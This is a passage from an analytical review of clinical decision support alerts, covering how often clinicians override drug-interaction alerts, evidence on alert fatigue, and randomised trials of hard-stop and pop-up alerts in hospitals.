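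Interaction alerts are much harder to interpret. Two of the studies in Poly and colleagues' review come from Nanji and colleagues, one on outpatients and one on inpatients. In the outpatient study, reviewers approved 92% of allergy overrides and 82% of duplicate-drug overrides, but only 12% of interaction overrides and 12% of kidney overrides. Among inpatients, they approved 96.5% of allergy overrides, 98% of duplicate-drug overrides and 62% of interaction overrides. (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, give the inpatient interaction figure as 26.4%, but they give exactly the same number for age-based alerts, so this is probably another slip.)

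The outpatient figure of 12% is hard to reconcile with Slight and colleagues, whose reviewers approved 68.2% of interaction overrides. The two studies cover the same three years, report the same interaction override rate of 60.2% and share authors, so they probably drew on many of the same alerts. Slight and colleagues also sampled the heaviest overriders, which should if anything have lowered the approval rate. The most likely explanation is that the two studies used different criteria.

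Slight and colleagues' data give two quite different rates of appropriate overrides, depending on whether the prescriber's follow-through counts. Of 496 overrides, 338 (68%) were judged appropriate at the first screening. A pharmacist then read the charts to see whether the prescriber had followed through on the reason given for the override, for example by ordering the test or changing the dose. The prescriber had done so in 214 cases, so the share of appropriate overrides falls to 43% if follow-through is required.

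The mistakes were also widespread, as 37 of the 62 prescribers had inappropriately overridden at least three of their eight alerts. The most common dangers were low blood pressure, for example from taking sildenafil with nitroglycerin, and serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction that can occur when certain antidepressants are combined with other drugs that raise serotonin. The system's owners had already tuned it to reduce false alarms, so irrelevant alerts can't fully explain the mistakes.

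### Intensive care and the meaning of risk

Poly and colleagues list three studies by Wong and colleagues from intensive care units, where mistakes might be worse because patients are frail and take many drugs. In the study that covered the most types of alert, prescribers overrode 91.9% of interaction alerts, and reviewers approved 82% of those overrides. For kidney alerts, the figures were 97.1% and 87.5%. Prescribers also overrode nearly all dose alerts, but reviewers approved only 43.9% of those overrides. In a second study by the same group, on dose alerts in intensive care during much of the same period, reviewers approved 88.8% of overrides.

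Rehr and colleagues' results differ even more from these. They reviewed 15 overrides of drug interaction alerts and judged none appropriate. They counted an override as inappropriate if the drug combination exposed the patient to the harm the alert warned of, however rare that harm was. Most of the 15 alerts involved drugs that prolong the QT interval, a measure of how long the heart takes to reset between beats. A long QT interval can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. Rehr and colleagues acknowledge that the prescribers may have considered these warnings inaccurate because intensive care staff monitor patients closely.

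Pharmacists at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium reviewed 3,959 overrides involving two QT-prolonging drugs in patients who were not critically ill. They intervened in 146 (3.7%) because the patient's QT interval was prolonged or nobody had recorded it, and accepted the override when the interval was normal. By the standard Rehr and colleagues applied to the same kind of risk in critically ill patients, most of these overrides would presumably have been mistakes.

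The Leuven standard fits the definition of a valid alert better, because a drug combination that is risky in general may require only the monitoring the patient already gets. But the standard depends on good monitoring, and a patient whose readings are normal now can have abnormal ones later. The zero at the bottom of the range for interactions is weak evidence in any case, because it is based on 15 overrides that prescribers had labelled in an unusual way.

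### 38,409 very severe alerts

*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) reports data from a hospital in Leuven. Over two years, its software produced 38,409 alerts for interactions that the hospital's experts had classed as very severe. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of these alerts, although each override required them to type a justification and confirm it with a password.

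Clinical pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the justifications and advised a change in only 453 cases, or 3.2%. Doctors accepted 79.2% of that advice.

The main reason is that the software raised an alert whenever a doctor ordered two interacting drugs within seven days of each other, even if the patient would stop one before starting the other. Half of the alerts were for a newer type of anticoagulant (blood thinner) ordered with another anticoagulant, and in most of these cases the doctor was switching the patient between them. Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides of this alert and found 88 (1.1%) in which the patient was actually due to get both drugs together. Doctors corrected all 88. Taking two anticoagulants together can cause serious bleeding, so the hospital can't safely do without this alert, even though it is usually unnecessary, more obviously so than any other very severe alert.

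Some other drug pairs were well above the 3.2% average. When prescribers overrode an alert about a statin and an interacting antibiotic, pharmacists advised a change in 12.6% of cases. The figure was 15.9% for alerts about valproic acid, an epilepsy drug, and carbapenems, antibiotics that can sharply lower its level in the blood. Prescribers overrode these two alerts 86.6% and 88.9% of the time, close to the overall rate. This suggests they weren't separating the more useful warnings from the rest very well.

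The pharmacists' judgement also has limits. The review service had half a full-time post, and its staff reviewed about 23 overrides per working day on top of other checks. Nearly all of those overrides were harmless. People who review a long run of harmless cases may come to expect the next one to be harmless too, as prescribers might.

In a survey of the prescribers, 88% of respondents called the system at least moderately useful, and 49% said an interaction alert had led them to change a prescription in the past three months. However, only about 11% of the physicians replied, and those interested in the system may have been more likely to reply.

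### How good overrides can hide lost alerts

A finding that most overrides are appropriate is only partly reassuring, because prescribers may still be overriding a large share of the valid alerts. Suppose a hospital's software produces 1,000 alerts, of which 150 are valid, and prescribers override 900. In the best case, all 100 alerts they follow are valid. The overrides then include the other 50 valid alerts, so 850 of the 900 overrides, or 94%, are appropriate, but prescribers have still overridden a third of the valid alerts.

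Prescribers might also be worse at choosing which alerts to follow. In the table, the number of overrides stays at 900, and only the number of valid alerts among those followed changes.

| Valid alerts among the 100 followed | Valid alerts among the 900 overridden | Share of overrides that are appropriate | Share of valid alerts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 94% | 33% |
| 60 | 90 | 90% | 60% |
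| 15 | 135 | 85% | 90% |
| 0 | 150 | 83% | 100% |

The third row shows the average result if prescribers picked the 100 alerts to follow at random, without reading any. Reviewers would still find 85% of the overrides appropriate, because 85% of all the alerts were invalid. The figure can't fall below 83% even if prescribers override every valid alert.

To interpret the share of overrides that reviewers judge appropriate, we need to know what share of all alerts are invalid. Suppose reviewers approve 84% of overrides at one hospital and 60% at another. Prescribers at the first hospital may be no more careful than those at the second, and their software may just produce more false alerts.

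Tukukino and colleagues' Swedish study gives some idea of that baseline, because the two physicians assessed every alert, whether or not the doctor had responded to it. The software showed 405 interaction alerts for 151 older patients, and action was justified for 35 of the alerts (9%). A doctor who ignored all 405 would have been right 91% of the time. Many of the missed actions were minor, such as taking thyroid and calcium tablets at different times of day, or switching to a stomach medicine that interacts less.

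The same reasoning makes the Leuven result less reassuring. If pharmacists would have advised a change in 3.2% of all 33,888 overrides, prescribers wrongly overrode about 1,070 alerts. They followed 4,521 others. If all of those were valid, prescribers overrode 19% of the valid alerts, but if only a quarter were, they overrode 49%. Van De Sijpe and colleagues did not review the alerts that prescribers followed, so we can't tell from their data which figure is closer. Applying the 3.2% to all overrides is also rough, because the pharmacists' system muted an alert for 14 days once they had reviewed it for a patient, and many of the unreviewed overrides must have been repeats.

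### What the logs and charts leave out

A log can record an override even when the prescriber then does what the alert advised, as with the warfarin patient's clotting test. At the Saudi hospital that Alanazi and colleagues studied, physicians overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. In 60% of those overrides, they said they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose, but the log can't show how often they did.

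In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. They most often said they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. Any of these may be the best next step before changing a treatment, because a single high reading is a poor basis for a new prescription.

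Clinicians sometimes override an alert with a reason that passes responsibility to someone else. Wright and colleagues point out that other users often can't see the reason, so the colleague who is supposed to deal with the problem may never learn of it. The log would then contain a plausible explanation for an alert that nobody acted on.

Chart reviewers can check for later tests and dose changes, and they sometimes find good reasons for an override that the log doesn't record. Slight and colleagues examined 80 overrides for which the prescriber had chosen "other" without explaining further. They found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of them, most often that the patient had taken both drugs together before. An unexplained override is therefore not proof of carelessness, but the prescriber may not have had the reason found in the notes in mind when she closed the alert.

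Reviewers also know only what somebody wrote down. If a doctor told her patient over the phone to stop one of the drugs but made no note of it, a reviewer would wrongly count the override as a mistake. If she prescribed a risky combination because she had misread the chart, the reviewer might think of a better justification than she had and count the override as appropriate. The first error overstates the rate of wrong overrides and the second understates it, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

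Timing is another difficulty in the Swedish study, because the two physicians looked at what remained to be done after the patients' own doctors had seen the alerts, possibly at several visits. All 20 warfarin alerts at the middle of the system's three levels concerned patients already having regular clotting tests. Their doctors may have arranged the tests because of earlier alerts or because everyone on warfarin needs them. If the alerts prompted some of this monitoring, the 9% figure understates how useful they were.

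Neither method can show why a clinician wrongly overrode an alert. Tiredness, misjudgement and a badly worded message can all leave the same log entry and no explanation in the chart. O'Sullivan and colleagues, like Ray and colleagues, found no consistent measure of fatigue in the studies they reviewed.

### Harm after an override

Most of the evidence concerns risks to patients, and few researchers have checked whether patients came to harm. Only 5 of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review assessed adverse drug events (injuries caused by medicines), and only 5 of the 44 in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed any clinical outcomes.

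Poly and colleagues report that inappropriate overrides increased adverse drug events in all five of the studies they reviewed. Three of the five are Wong and colleagues' studies of intensive care, where staff watch patients closely enough to notice many injuries that would go unrecorded elsewhere. The review gives no rates, so it doesn't show how large the increase was or how common the injuries were.

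Injuries are hard to study because most wrong overrides don't cause one. Slight and colleagues had a fairly large sample of 158 inappropriate overrides. If each had raised a patient's chance of a serious bleed from 1% to 5%, about eight patients would have bled, including one or two who would have bled anyway. Many interactions are less dangerous than that. A reviewer would also have to decide which bleeds the drugs had caused, knowing that the doctor had ignored a warning.

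Patients whose alerts were wrongly overridden may also differ from the others in other ways. Someone with failing kidneys who takes ten medicines gets more alerts, so doctors have more chances to override one wrongly. That person is also more likely to be injured by a drug, whatever the doctors do. A higher injury rate after inappropriate overrides is therefore good evidence that reviewers can recognise risky prescriptions, but weaker evidence that following the alerts would have prevented the injuries.

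Research on overrides also leaves out the harm caused by following alerts. A doctor who follows an invalid alert may withhold an antibiotic that the patient needed or replace a painkiller with a less effective one. If the patient gets worse as a result, the log records only that the doctor accepted the alert, so a reviewer studying overrides won't examine the case.

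## Whether more alerts make clinicians respond less

Reviews of overrides show how clinicians respond to the alerts they already get. Alert fatigue is the causal claim that the same clinicians would respond better if they got fewer alerts, or fewer irrelevant ones. The clearest test would be to randomly assign clinicians to receive more or fewer alerts. The main studies of clinicians at work instead compare those who happened to receive many alerts with those who received few, or follow one group over months or years. Most find that heavier exposure is associated with a weaker response, but their results differ on which kind of exposure matters.

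### Reminders at New York health centres

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue, overload and desensitisation, using records from the Institute for Family Health, a network of community health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, 112 of its primary care clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician got about 4,200 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them.

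To test for overload, Ancker and colleagues measured how much work clinicians had by their patients and visits per year, and how complex it was partly by the number of alerts per visit. They also wanted to count uninformative messages, but there were more than a million messages to judge, so they instead counted repeats, which were messages the same clinician had already seen about the same patient that year. For a typical clinician, about a quarter of reminders and about a third of drug alerts were repeats.

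The amount of work made no detectable difference, but each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, and each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a 10% lower rate. These decreases are relative, so if a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, a similar clinician who gets four would accept 14%.

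In that example, the first clinician accepts 0.60 reminders per visit and the second 0.56, so the fourth reminder doesn't increase the number accepted. Perhaps clinicians have time to act on only so many reminders in a visit, which would be a form of overload. Or perhaps the fourth reminder usually doesn't apply to the patient and both clinicians accept the same useful ones, in which case the second clinician is making no mistake. Ancker and colleagues could not distinguish these possibilities because they didn't know which reminders were valid.

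The link between repeats and acceptance has a similar problem, though it looks too small to explain the result. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its later appearances, so a larger share of repeats would lower the acceptance rate even if nobody's attention changed. But even if every repeat followed an override, a rough calculation from the study's median figures gives a relative fall in acceptance of about 2.5% for each five-percentage-point rise in repeats, compared with the 10% observed.

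Accepting few reminders could also cause clinicians to get more reminders per visit, and more repeats. A clinician who dismisses a vaccination reminder will presumably see it again at the patient's next visit, because the vaccination is still overdue. Ancker and colleagues' analysis mainly compares clinicians with each other, so it can't show whether the low acceptance or the extra reminders came first.

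Another of their results also counts against the overload explanation. Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, about 91% more for each additional drug alert. Ancker and colleagues suspect that a hidden difference between patients, such as the number of medicines they take, explains this. That is plausible, but if hidden differences can produce a rise of that size, they might also produce some of the 30% fall.

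### When there is no room to fall

The drug alerts at the same health centres provide much less evidence, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them. The median clinician's acceptance rate rounded to 0.0%. A rate that is already near zero can't fall much further, even if clinicians pay less attention to the alerts (a floor effect).

Suppose a clinician receives 1,000 drug alerts in a year and accepts three. If more alerts cut her acceptance rate by 30%, she would accept about two, and a difference of one alert could easily be chance. The estimated effect of repeats was slightly larger for drug alerts than for reminders, with acceptance falling 16% for each five-point rise in repeats. But the confidence interval ran from a 32% fall to a 3% rise.

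It is also unclear how the acceptance rate became so low. The network had used its record system since 2003, so clinicians may have tired of these alerts years earlier, or they may have found most of them useless from the start. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%, and the gap remained after adjusting for how ill their patients were. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners follow guidelines more closely, or that they have less training in pharmacology and so learn something from the alerts more often. If the second explanation is right, the physicians' rate was low partly because they already knew the information in the alerts.

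### Do new reminders wear out?

To look for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues tracked clinicians' response to six reminders that were launched during the study, ran for at least six months and reached enough clinicians to analyse. The response peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for people over 65. That fall may have happened because more patients will already have had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. For two other reminders, the response rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined. The other three showed no clear pattern.

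This is evidence against rapid desensitisation to individual reminders, but the sample was small, with only six reminders and 46 clinicians. The clinicians were also getting thousands of reminders a year already. If that had worn down their response to reminders in general, their response to the new ones would not have started high and then fallen. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that such heavy exposure may have masked effects of both overload and desensitisation.

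Embi and Leonard (2012) found the opposite in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, which followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks as their record system alerted them to patients who might be eligible for a clinical trial. The physicians' response rate fell by 2.7% with each time period and ended between 30% and 40%. A trade report, Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*, gives response rates of about 50% at the start and 35% in the last week. Another, Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*, gives the number of alerts as 907.

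Both trade reports give the period as two weeks, whereas Ancker and colleagues describe the fall as weekly. Two weeks fits the other figures better. A response rate of 50% that fell by 2.7% every two weeks would be about 31% after 36 weeks, compared with about 19% if it fell by that much every week.

The 907 alerts average about five per physician over eight months, or one every seven weeks. That is hardly enough to overload anyone, so the decline looks more like desensitisation. But physicians may also have run short of suitable patients. They could have referred the obvious candidates early and then seen alerts about people who had already declined or didn't qualify. According to Health Data Management, referrals fell from about 33% to 9%, much more steeply than responses. A loss of interest in the trial would produce that pattern, and so would a shortage of willing patients, since physicians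 would still answer the alerts but have nobody to refer.

Embi and Leonard's work was part of a study that randomly assigned which physicians received the alert, but not how many alerts each received or when. The decline therefore comes from a before-and-after comparison, and anything else that changed over the 36 weeks could have contributed to it.

### One depression alert over 41 months

Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*, followed a single alert, which avoided the problem of comparing different mixtures of alerts. At UCLA Health, a large academic health system in Los Angeles, many patients answer a depression questionnaire before seeing the doctor. A score above 4, which suggests at least mild depression, triggered a passive alert. The researchers counted a response if the doctor added a diagnosis, opened a link to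 guidance, or clicked a button to record, for example, that she had started treatment or that the patient had refused it.

The data cover 55,649 visits to 418 physicians between September 2017 and February 2021. For each visit, Murad and colleagues counted the non-medication alerts the physician had seen in the previous 90 days. They divided the visits into four nearly equal groups by this count and adjusted for patient and physician characteristics, such as the patient's depression score and the physician's specialty.

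| Alerts seen in the previous 90 days | Adjusted probability of a response | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Under 125 | 39.3% | 1 (comparison group) |
| 125–333 | 42.0% | 1.12 |
| 334–720 | 31.5% | 0.71 |
| Over 720 | 19.8% | 0.38 |

The probability of a response was about half as high in the most exposed group as in the least exposed. The odds ratio of 0.38 means that the odds, rather than the probability, were 62% lower.

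The second group responded slightly more often than the first, which a simple account of fatigue doesn't predict. Murad and colleagues suggest that a moderate number of alerts makes physicians more attentive. Another possible explanation is that physicians who see fewer than two alerts per working day do little clinic work and don't know the alert well. The difference is under three percentage points, which is too small to matter much.

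Other alerts in the same visit affected responses less than past exposure did. The adjusted probability of a response was 35.2% with no competing alert, 30.8% with one and 29.7% with three or more. Competing alerts reduced responses only among physicians in the middle two exposure groups. The difference in the lowest group could have been due to chance, and Murad and colleagues suspect another floor effect in the highest.

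In the study, physicians responded to between 50% and 60% of the depression alerts each month from September 2017 to January 2019. In June 2019, the average number of competing alerts in these visits doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. The response rate then fell gradually over many months, starting before a major software upgrade in November 2019 and California's Covid-19 shutdown in March 2020.

The slow decline in response to the depression alert is more consistent with physicians learning, from months of other alerts, to pay less attention to alerts in general. That is closer to learned distrust, or to desensitisation that spreads from one alert to another, than to overload in the moment. If physicians had just grown tired of the depression alert, their response should have begun to fall during those first 16 months. If the new alerts had only competed for attention within each visit, the response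 should have fallen abruptly in June 2019, when the number of competing alerts doubled.

Murad and colleagues also repeated the analysis comparing each physician with herself at different times, and the odds ratios hardly changed. Lasting differences between physicians, such as conscientiousness, therefore can't explain the result. This is an important advantage over Ancker and colleagues' comparison.

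The analysis doesn't account for changes over time that affected everyone. Exposure to alerts rose after June 2019, and the model did not include the date, so any other trend from then on would look like an effect of exposure. Repeat patients could have produced such a trend. The 55,649 visits involved only 40,474 patients, so at least 27% of the alerts concerned someone who had already triggered one. Over time, physicians would more often have seen the alert for a patient whose depression they or a colleague had already dealt with. The researchers adjusted for recorded diagnoses and recent antidepressant prescriptions, which should remove some but not all of this effect.

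A physician could also provide care without responding to the alert. One who discussed the patient's mood and arranged therapy, but ignored the panel, counted as not responding. Psychiatrists had an adjusted response rate of 7.8%, presumably because they didn't need an alert to think about depression. Physicians also hadn't stopped reading the alert altogether, since the odds of a response rose by about 5% with each point on the depression score. The odds were about twice as high for a patient who scored 20 as for one who scored 5.

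### Reconciling the studies

Ancker and colleagues found signs of overload but not of desensitisation, while Embi and Leonard's physicians responded less and less to an alert they rarely saw. Murad and colleagues found that past exposure mattered more than competition between alerts within a visit. These findings may conflict partly because the groups of clinicians started from different points. The median clinician at the New York health centres received about 4,200 reminders a year, or roughly 1,000 every 90 days, which would have fallen in the most exposed group at UCLA. The New York median for accepting reminders was 19%, and the most exposed physicians at UCLA responded to the depression alert about 20% of the time. The match may be a coincidence, since the two studies measured different responses. But if the New York clinicians had already been through the kind of decline that began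 at UCLA in 2019, that would help explain why their response to new reminders stayed flat.

The New York result also does not show that being rushed is harmless. Ancker and colleagues counted visits over a year, which mostly separates full-time from part-time clinicians. A part-time doctor can have frantic days, and the records did not cover time pressure or interruptions.

Other evidence on alert volume is also mixed. According to Ancker and colleagues, the 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden, and neither did a later study by Bryant and colleagues. Comparisons between hospitals are a weak test, however, because a hospital with fewer alerts may also have chosen different ones. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* followed doctors at one hospital for 18 months and found that those who received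 more alerts had larger increases in their override rates. According to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, the override rate for allergy alerts at two American academic centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. That rise was slow, and the software and the patients' allergy lists may also have changed over those nine years.

Very little of this research measures the most important outcome, whether clinicians wrongly override more valid alerts when they receive more alerts in total. Ancker and colleagues cite one chart review that comes close. Reviewers judged whether overrides of warfarin interaction alerts were appropriate, and the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of less critical alerts shown at the same time. This supports overload more directly than the reminder data do, but patients who trigger many alerts at once are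 also harder to treat, which might explain the association.

### The causes that clinicians name

Interviews can provide some of the reasons that logs don't record. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. The doctors complained when alerts were irrelevant or repetitive, or when several arrived at once, but they rarely blamed the total number of alerts. This agrees fairly well with the New York findings on repeats and on reminders per visit.

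Timing was a common complaint. Some alerts appeared as soon as a doctor opened a patient's chart to do something else. One doctor said that updating a patient's resuscitation plan was not a priority at that moment. An override for this reason is weak evidence of whether the alert was valid, and the doctor might have acted on it an hour later.

Responsibility also mattered. Doctors paid less attention to an alert that went to the whole team, or to one about a drug that a senior colleague had told them to order. One doctor was grateful for alerts about medicines at discharge because she would be legally responsible for any mistake. Junior doctors also learned from each other how to treat alerts, and one described watching colleagues complain and click through them. A new doctor could pick up the habit before she had seen many alerts herself, so counting her past alerts would not measure this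 influence.

Whether an alert seems relevant depends on who receives it. Biady, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, showed 20 doctors and pharmacists the 20 most frequent interaction alerts at an Australian teaching hospital. General practitioners were the most likely to consider them relevant and important, and hospital doctors the least likely, though each group had only four people. One hospital doctor said the standard drugs for nausea triggered these alerts almost daily, while a general practitioner said she would not start such a combination herself. The hospital doctors had seen the alerts more often, but their patients were also under close monitoring, so either repetition or lower risk could explain their indifference.

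All 20 alerts carried the same "major" label, and a hospital pharmacist told Biady and colleagues that seeing it so often made it seem less important. Other participants wanted to know how many patients in a hundred or a thousand would be harmed. Clinicians in the *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* similarly distinguished alerts by risk, and one was willing to tolerate false alerts when the danger was serious, which is reasonable if the expected benefit of preventing harm outweighs the burden of the extra alerts.

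General practitioners complain more about the number of alerts. *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (Litchfield, 2025) reviewed nine studies of their views, published between 2003 and 2021, five of them from the United Kingdom. In four of the nine, doctors said they could not process so many alerts. They also disliked pop-ups that blocked the patient's notes until they answered, and one compared such an alert to someone bursting into the room during a consultation.

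Much of the burden on these doctors came from the work needed to act on alerts. One described having six or seven reminders in a visit and, after dealing with three or four, reaching one about drugs to prevent clots. Acting on it would have taken another five or ten minutes, so the doctor left it. Reading the reminder takes seconds, and a clearer message would not have given the doctor enough time to act on it. This kind of overload would also keep the number of accepted reminders per visit roughly constant, as in the New York data.

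Some general practitioners valued alerts even when they dismissed them. One thought that reflecting briefly before closing an alert might still be useful, and another had seen certain warnings so often that he knew them before they appeared. If he then avoids the dangerous combinations they warn about, he may have good reason to override most of the alerts he still gets, so some of the apparent decline in attention may be due to learning.

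### What self-report leaves open

Newton and colleagues identified failing to notice alerts as one form of fatigue, but people can't report alerts they never noticed. Many of the junior doctors said they could recognise a familiar alert from its title or layout and dismiss it without feeling tired. They may have been right about those alerts, but allergy and interaction alerts often looked alike, and a doctor who confused them would feel just as efficient as one who didn't. Newton and colleagues had no log data to check how often doctors confused them.

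The interviewer also asked directly about alert fatigue, which encourages people to explain their overrides that way. It is hard for clinicians to know whether they closed an alert because it was the tenth that morning, because they were in a hurry or because it looked wrong. Interviews with 20 volunteers can identify possible causes but can't show how much each contributes.

Many of the doctors in Newton and colleagues' study thought that senior doctors suffered more from alert fatigue, yet the more experienced ones said that they suffered less than when they were junior. Log data partly support the experienced doctors' account. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, residents in an emergency department overrode 64% of alerts and faculty physicians 56%, and the gap remained after adjustment for specialty and how ill the patients were. But residents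 received about nine in ten of the alerts, and they may have been carrying out their seniors' decisions. Their higher override rate could reflect exposure, inexperience or lack of authority.

Self-report is weakest as evidence of harm. Some of the junior doctors had seen patients miss doses or be prescribed medicines they were allergic to, and they linked this to alert fatigue. They may well be right, but the researchers did not check whether an alert had appeared in those cases or whether anyone had read it.

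## Randomised trials of stronger and more insistent alerts

Researchers have run more than a hundred randomised trials of clinical decision support, mostly of alerts. A typical trial tests whether a single alert improves the care it targets. Some also test the effect of making an alert harder to ignore.

### A near hard stop for warfarin

Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, chose warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the drug pair from the opening example. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, he considered their interaction one of the very few that research has shown to matter. An alert about it was therefore more worth a clinician's time than most alerts.

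According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, Strom's team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals, nearly all of them trainee doctors, to a new alert or to usual practice. The new alert appeared when a clinician ordered either drug for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both together, with a message that the order could not go through. The clinician could get past the alert by entering that the antibiotic was for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems, or could bypass the software by phoning the pharmacist.

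In usual practice, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the drug combination. Penn Medicine and HealthExec both describe these phone calls, but AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) describes the comparison condition as a less stringent warning.

The team counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

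| | Near hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug reordered | 83 | 128 |

After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the near hard stop (odds ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33). But the block also delayed needed treatment for four patients, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The university's ethics board stopped the trial in February 2007, about a month before its planned end. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four was harmed.

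The same board had first objected to the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that leaving half of the clinicians with phone calls would be unethical. HealthExec reports that the board let the trial go ahead only on the condition that someone monitored the patients for harm. Without that condition, the delays might never have been noticed.

The measure of success also has a serious weakness, because it counts giving up on a drug that the patient needs as a success. At least some of the four delays are therefore probably among the 111 desired responses. Reordering the drug counts as a failure, even if the clinician also arranges extra clotting tests. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year at these hospitals still received both drugs after the trial, sometimes with good reason. The ten-minute limit may also have put usual practice at a disadvantage, because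 a pharmacist could call later and still get the order changed.

Taking the figures at face value, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have had the desired response under usual practice, so the block changed about 85 more orders, or about 21 for each of the four delays. The trial was too small to show how many bleeds those changes prevented. If the combination raised the risk of a serious bleed from 1% to 5%, as in the earlier invented example, they would have prevented three or four. That benefit would seem to outweigh four harmless delays, but four cases are too few to show that such delays are usually harmless. Even if half of all such delays injured the patient, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the four did.

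### When the alert only demands an answer

At about the same time, Strom's team tested a milder change. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) studied 1,963 clinicians and alerts about combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, which can also cause bleeding. One group got a custom alert that they had to answer, and the other got the commercial system's passive alert.

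Requiring clinicians to answer the alert made no detectable difference. They gave the desired response to 114 of 464 custom alerts (25%) and 154 of 560 passive ones (28%). The adjusted odds ratio for inappropriate ordering was 1.22 (confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). The custom alert may therefore have reduced inappropriate ordering somewhat or increased it, but an effect as large as that of the near hard stop is very unlikely.

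The strength of the alert is a plausible explanation for the difference between the trials' results, but it may not explain all of it, because the drug pairs and comparison groups also differed. A clinician can answer an alert without reconsidering the order, whereas the near hard stop required a specific medical reason or a conversation with a pharmacist. In Leuven, prescribers overrode most very severe alerts even though they had to type a justification and a password to do so.

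Physicians don't always change an order, even after a compulsory call. In the earlier study of password overrides, they went ahead with about two-thirds of the contraindicated pairs, compared with 43% of the orders that triggered the near hard stop in Philadelphia. Some of those physicians may have had good reasons, and others may have found it easier to defend a decision than to change it.

### Pop-ups for acute kidney injury

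An alert can also be insistent by appearing repeatedly. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested such an alert and tracked both patient outcomes and clinicians' orders. Acute kidney injury is an abrupt fall in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It has no symptoms of its own and clinicians often miss it, so an alert seemed likely to help.

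*For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review written for children's kidney specialists, describes Wilson's earlier trial at the University of Pennsylvania, which compared 1,201 patients whose clinicians got an alert with 1,192 who had usual care. After seven days, the groups did not differ on a combined measure of kidney function, dialysis and deaths, or in how often clinicians consulted a kidney specialist or prescribed drugs that can damage the kidneys.

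The 2021 trial covered 6,030 patients at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. Software detected kidney injury from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, and randomly assigned each patient to the alert or to usual care. For patients in the alert group, a pop-up appeared every time a clinician who could write orders opened the chart. Once a clinician agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, the pop-up was turned off for 48 hours, but only for that clinician. The pop-up linked to relevant tests but did not recommend any treatment.

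Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group had worsening kidney injury, went on dialysis or died (relative risk 1.02, interval 0.93 to 1.13). The alert made clinicians slightly more likely to record the injury on the problem list (70% of patients, compared with 63% under usual care) and to order intravenous fluids within a day (38.4%, compared with 34.8%).

There was a worrying difference in deaths between hospitals that the average did not show. At the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 59 patients in the alert group died (15.6%) and 33 in the usual-care group (8.6%), a relative risk of 1.82 (interval 1.22 to 2.72). At the four teaching hospitals, the relative risk of death was 0.89 (interval 0.74 to 1.06), so the alert had no clear effect on deaths there.

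Extra fluid is one possible cause. It can be dangerous for people with heart failure, which 44% of the patients had. But Wilson and colleagues found no sign that the changes in care they measured accounted for the outcomes. Wilson also wondered whether the alerts had distracted clinicians, and told Medical Xpress (*Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks*, 2021) that there was no single clear cause.

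Chance may also be part of the explanation. The researchers had planned to compare hospitals, but they decided to divide them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. The difference, one extra death for every 14 patients in the alert group, is also suspiciously large for a pop-up that changed most of the measured care by only a few percentage points. Even so, chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large, and a hospital that uses such an alert has good reason to check its own death rates. The ethics boards had waived patients' consent partly because they thought the alert was unlikely to affect patients' welfare, and like the board in Philadelphia, they may have misjudged what an alert could do.

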